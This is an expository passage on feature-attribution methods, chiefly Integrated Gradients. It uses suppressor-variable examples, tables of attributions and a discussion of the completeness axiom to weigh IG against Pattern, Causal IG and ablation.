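Tests against known answers can serve as a dry run. Before explaining the network of interest, a developer trains another network that is certain to use a known feature and checks that the planned method finds it. A single failure refutes the claim that the method reliably finds such features. Finding a watermark, however, is only weak evidence that the method would find a faint blur.

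### A feature that only cancels noise

A feature can be useful to a model even if, unlike a planted watermark, it does not predict the label on its own. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects blood pressure for age, although age alone does not predict who is ill. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

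Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe the simplest case. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature records the target plus some noise η, and the other records only the noise:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The model F = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Its partial derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere, so IG with a zero baseline gives (x₁, −x₂).

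Suppose the noise is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. Then x₁ alone predicts the target correctly two thirds of the time, x₂ alone does no better than chance, and the two together always predict it correctly.

| Target z | Noise | Input | Output | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| −1 | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | (1, −2) |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | (3, −2) |

In the second row, the feature that carries no information about the target gets the larger attribution, and the informative feature's attribution has the opposite sign to the output. Wilming and colleagues study a more general version in which the noise is normally distributed and only partly shared. In that version, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's.

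Their printed formula for IG contains the squares of the feature values, which a linear model cannot produce. The correct attribution is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. Their conclusion still holds after this correction, except that a suppressor equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution, as the first row of the table shows.

No other choice of path would help, because the model is linear.

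### The model or the data

Whether −2 is an error depends on the question. At least three reasonable questions about x₂ have different answers.

| Question about x₂ | Answer |
|---|---|
| What happens to the output if someone edits the recorded x₂ and leaves x₁ alone? | It falls by 1 for each unit added |
| What happens to the output if the noise itself changes? | Nothing, because x₁ changes too |
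| Does x₂ alone help to predict z? | No |

IG answers the first question correctly. In the first two rows of the earlier table, x₁ is 1, so the model needs x₂ to predict the right target. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know that if the sensor that records x₂ got stuck at zero, accuracy would drop from 100% to 67%.

Haufe and colleagues think most users are asking about the data. They propose a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*, under which a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Researchers looking for the causes of a disease need this property, and so do doctors choosing what to treat. Without it, an auditor could mistake an attribution to gender for evidence of discrimination when a hiring model uses gender only to remove its influence from a biased test score.

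The property conflicts with completeness for any method that uses only the model, the input and the baseline. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the input is (1, 2), so F = x₁ − x₂ = −1. If x₂ is the pure noise, as above, the property requires A₂ = 0, and completeness then gives (−1, 0). But suppose the data came from a different process, x₁ = η and x₂ = η − z. F is still a perfect model, but x₁ is now the pure noise, so the attribution must be (0, −1). The model, input and baseline are the same in both cases, so the method cannot give both answers.

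A method therefore has to use information about the data. Pattern, a method Haufe and colleagues favour, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the original example this is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as they want. But if the data also contain a copy of the target, x₃ = z, which the model doesn't use, Pattern gives x₃ an importance of 1 as well. This violates the dummy axiom and would mislead the engineer.

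Causal IG, the October 2026 method that passes credit back to causes, also handles the example if someone supplies the right causal graph. It moves the credit of η for the noise in x₁ to x₂, where it cancels the −η and leaves attributions of (z, 0). This also explains why ordinary IG did so badly when the Causal IG paper compared feature rankings with the true effects of changing the features. Those known answers described the process that produced the data.

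Removal tests lead to the opposite conclusion. They score a method higher when removing the features it credits makes predictions worse. Wilming and colleagues show that deleting the suppressor does this, so the credit that IG gives to x₂ counts in its favor.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues list newer benchmarks with known answers, including one that adds artificial lesions to brain scans and another that uses a text dataset balanced by gender. They also cite a controlled study in which explanation methods favoured visually striking features, whether or not those features carried information about the target. Some of those features had been absent during training. Haufe and colleagues consider such benchmarks useful for exposing failures but only a partial validation, because no artificial dataset covers everything that matters in a real one.

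### Consistency and correctness

Sundararajan and colleagues hoped that axioms would rule out artefacts of the method, so that a strange attribution would reflect the network. The suppressor partly supports them, because the −2 looks strange but accurately describes the model.

The model w + 10u(1 − u)v is a harder case for them. IG satisfies every axiom on the 2017 list, but its attributions of −5/3 to u and 5/3 to v come entirely from grey values of u that never occur in the data. The inputs along the straight line are unnatural, like those in the experiments they distrusted, and the axioms allow them.

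Haufe and colleagues accept the axioms as "meaningful sanity checks" but deny that they define a correct explanation. The 2017 paper is close to this view, at least on completeness. It calls completeness a check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive, and says this is clearly desirable when people use the model's score as a number. Its example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. If a customer pays 300 dollars more than the baseline customer, it makes sense to ask for amounts that add up to 300 dollars.

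Kumar and colleagues took a stronger position in 2020, denying that axioms from game theory suit the purposes of explanation. Cost sharing gives this some support. Departments that share a telephone bill have to pay all of it, so their shares must add up to the total whether or not anyone accepts the axiom, but a photograph's label involves no amount that has to be paid. The premium is close to being a bill, though, so the denial is too sweeping if it is meant to cover every use.

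### The argument about completeness

Commenters argued over the completeness axiom under the Apollo Research post that derives IG from a requirement about rotated coordinates. One was sceptical of IG because they saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and did not think anyone needs completeness. They thought that no sensible attribution method achieves it, including methods for assigning credit for decisions.

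The two objections are connected. Samet and Tauman's theorem on prices allows any weighting of the gradients along the line unless revenue must equal cost, in which case the weights must be equal. Ignoring the derivative near the baseline while keeping Samet and Tauman's other axioms therefore requires giving up completeness.

A reply defended completeness as a way of normalising attributions, arguing that unbounded attributions hardly seem to be attributions. But completeness fixes only their sum. In the suppressor example with η = 1,000 and z = 1, IG gives attributions of 1,001 and −1,000 for an output of 1. Non-decreasing positivity is the axiom that limits individual attributions, because it ties each one to the feature's steepest slope.

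An obvious alternative is ablation, which sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. The two methods can be compared on a model that needs both features and a model for which either feature is enough, at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline.

| Model | IG | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed: x₁x₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| Either is enough: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

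This is the sceptic's strongest case. Completeness and symmetry preservation force the even split in both rows, so any method that satisfies them gives the two models the same attributions at this input. Ablation gives them different attributions, and each of its numbers has a plain meaning. But in the second row it gives both features zero, as if the model ignored them. Zhou and colleagues make the same complaint about tests that remove features one by one. Completeness prevents that particular mistake, because the attributions have to account for the output of 1.

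Ablation and IG also differ in how much computation they need. For a single effect, ablation needs less, because it takes one run of the network. To measure the effect of every feature in one layer on every feature in the next, with d features in each, ablation takes about d² runs. IG takes about d times the number of steps, though each step also needs a backward pass. With 1,000 features and 50 steps, ablation takes about a million runs and IG about 50,000. This is a good reason to use IG, but it has no bearing on whether its answers are right.

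The Apollo researchers also gave up completeness at a later stage, when they wanted one number for how strongly two features interact across a whole dataset. Positive and negative attributions would cancel in a plain average, so they used the root mean square, which gives 1 instead of 0 for attributions of 1 and −1 on two inputs. They acknowledge that the result is no longer complete but say it seems workable in practice, which suggests that measuring the strength of an interaction doesn't require completeness.

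### Axioms as a guide to context

Early in their 2025 paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that the axiomatic approach ensures that a method accurately tracks the contributions of features. They conclude, more modestly, that the distinctive axioms indicate when to prefer IG.

This view fits the evidence better than a claim of correctness does. Someone who divides an insurance premium can ask whether proportionality is fair to customers, and choose IG or Shapley–Shubik accordingly. But this view directs attention to the axioms on which those two methods differ, and many of the failures in these tests come from the axioms they share. In the suppressor example, completeness, linearity and dummy are enough to determine the attributions, so both methods give the same unhelpful number to a doctor who wants to know whether age predicts the disease.
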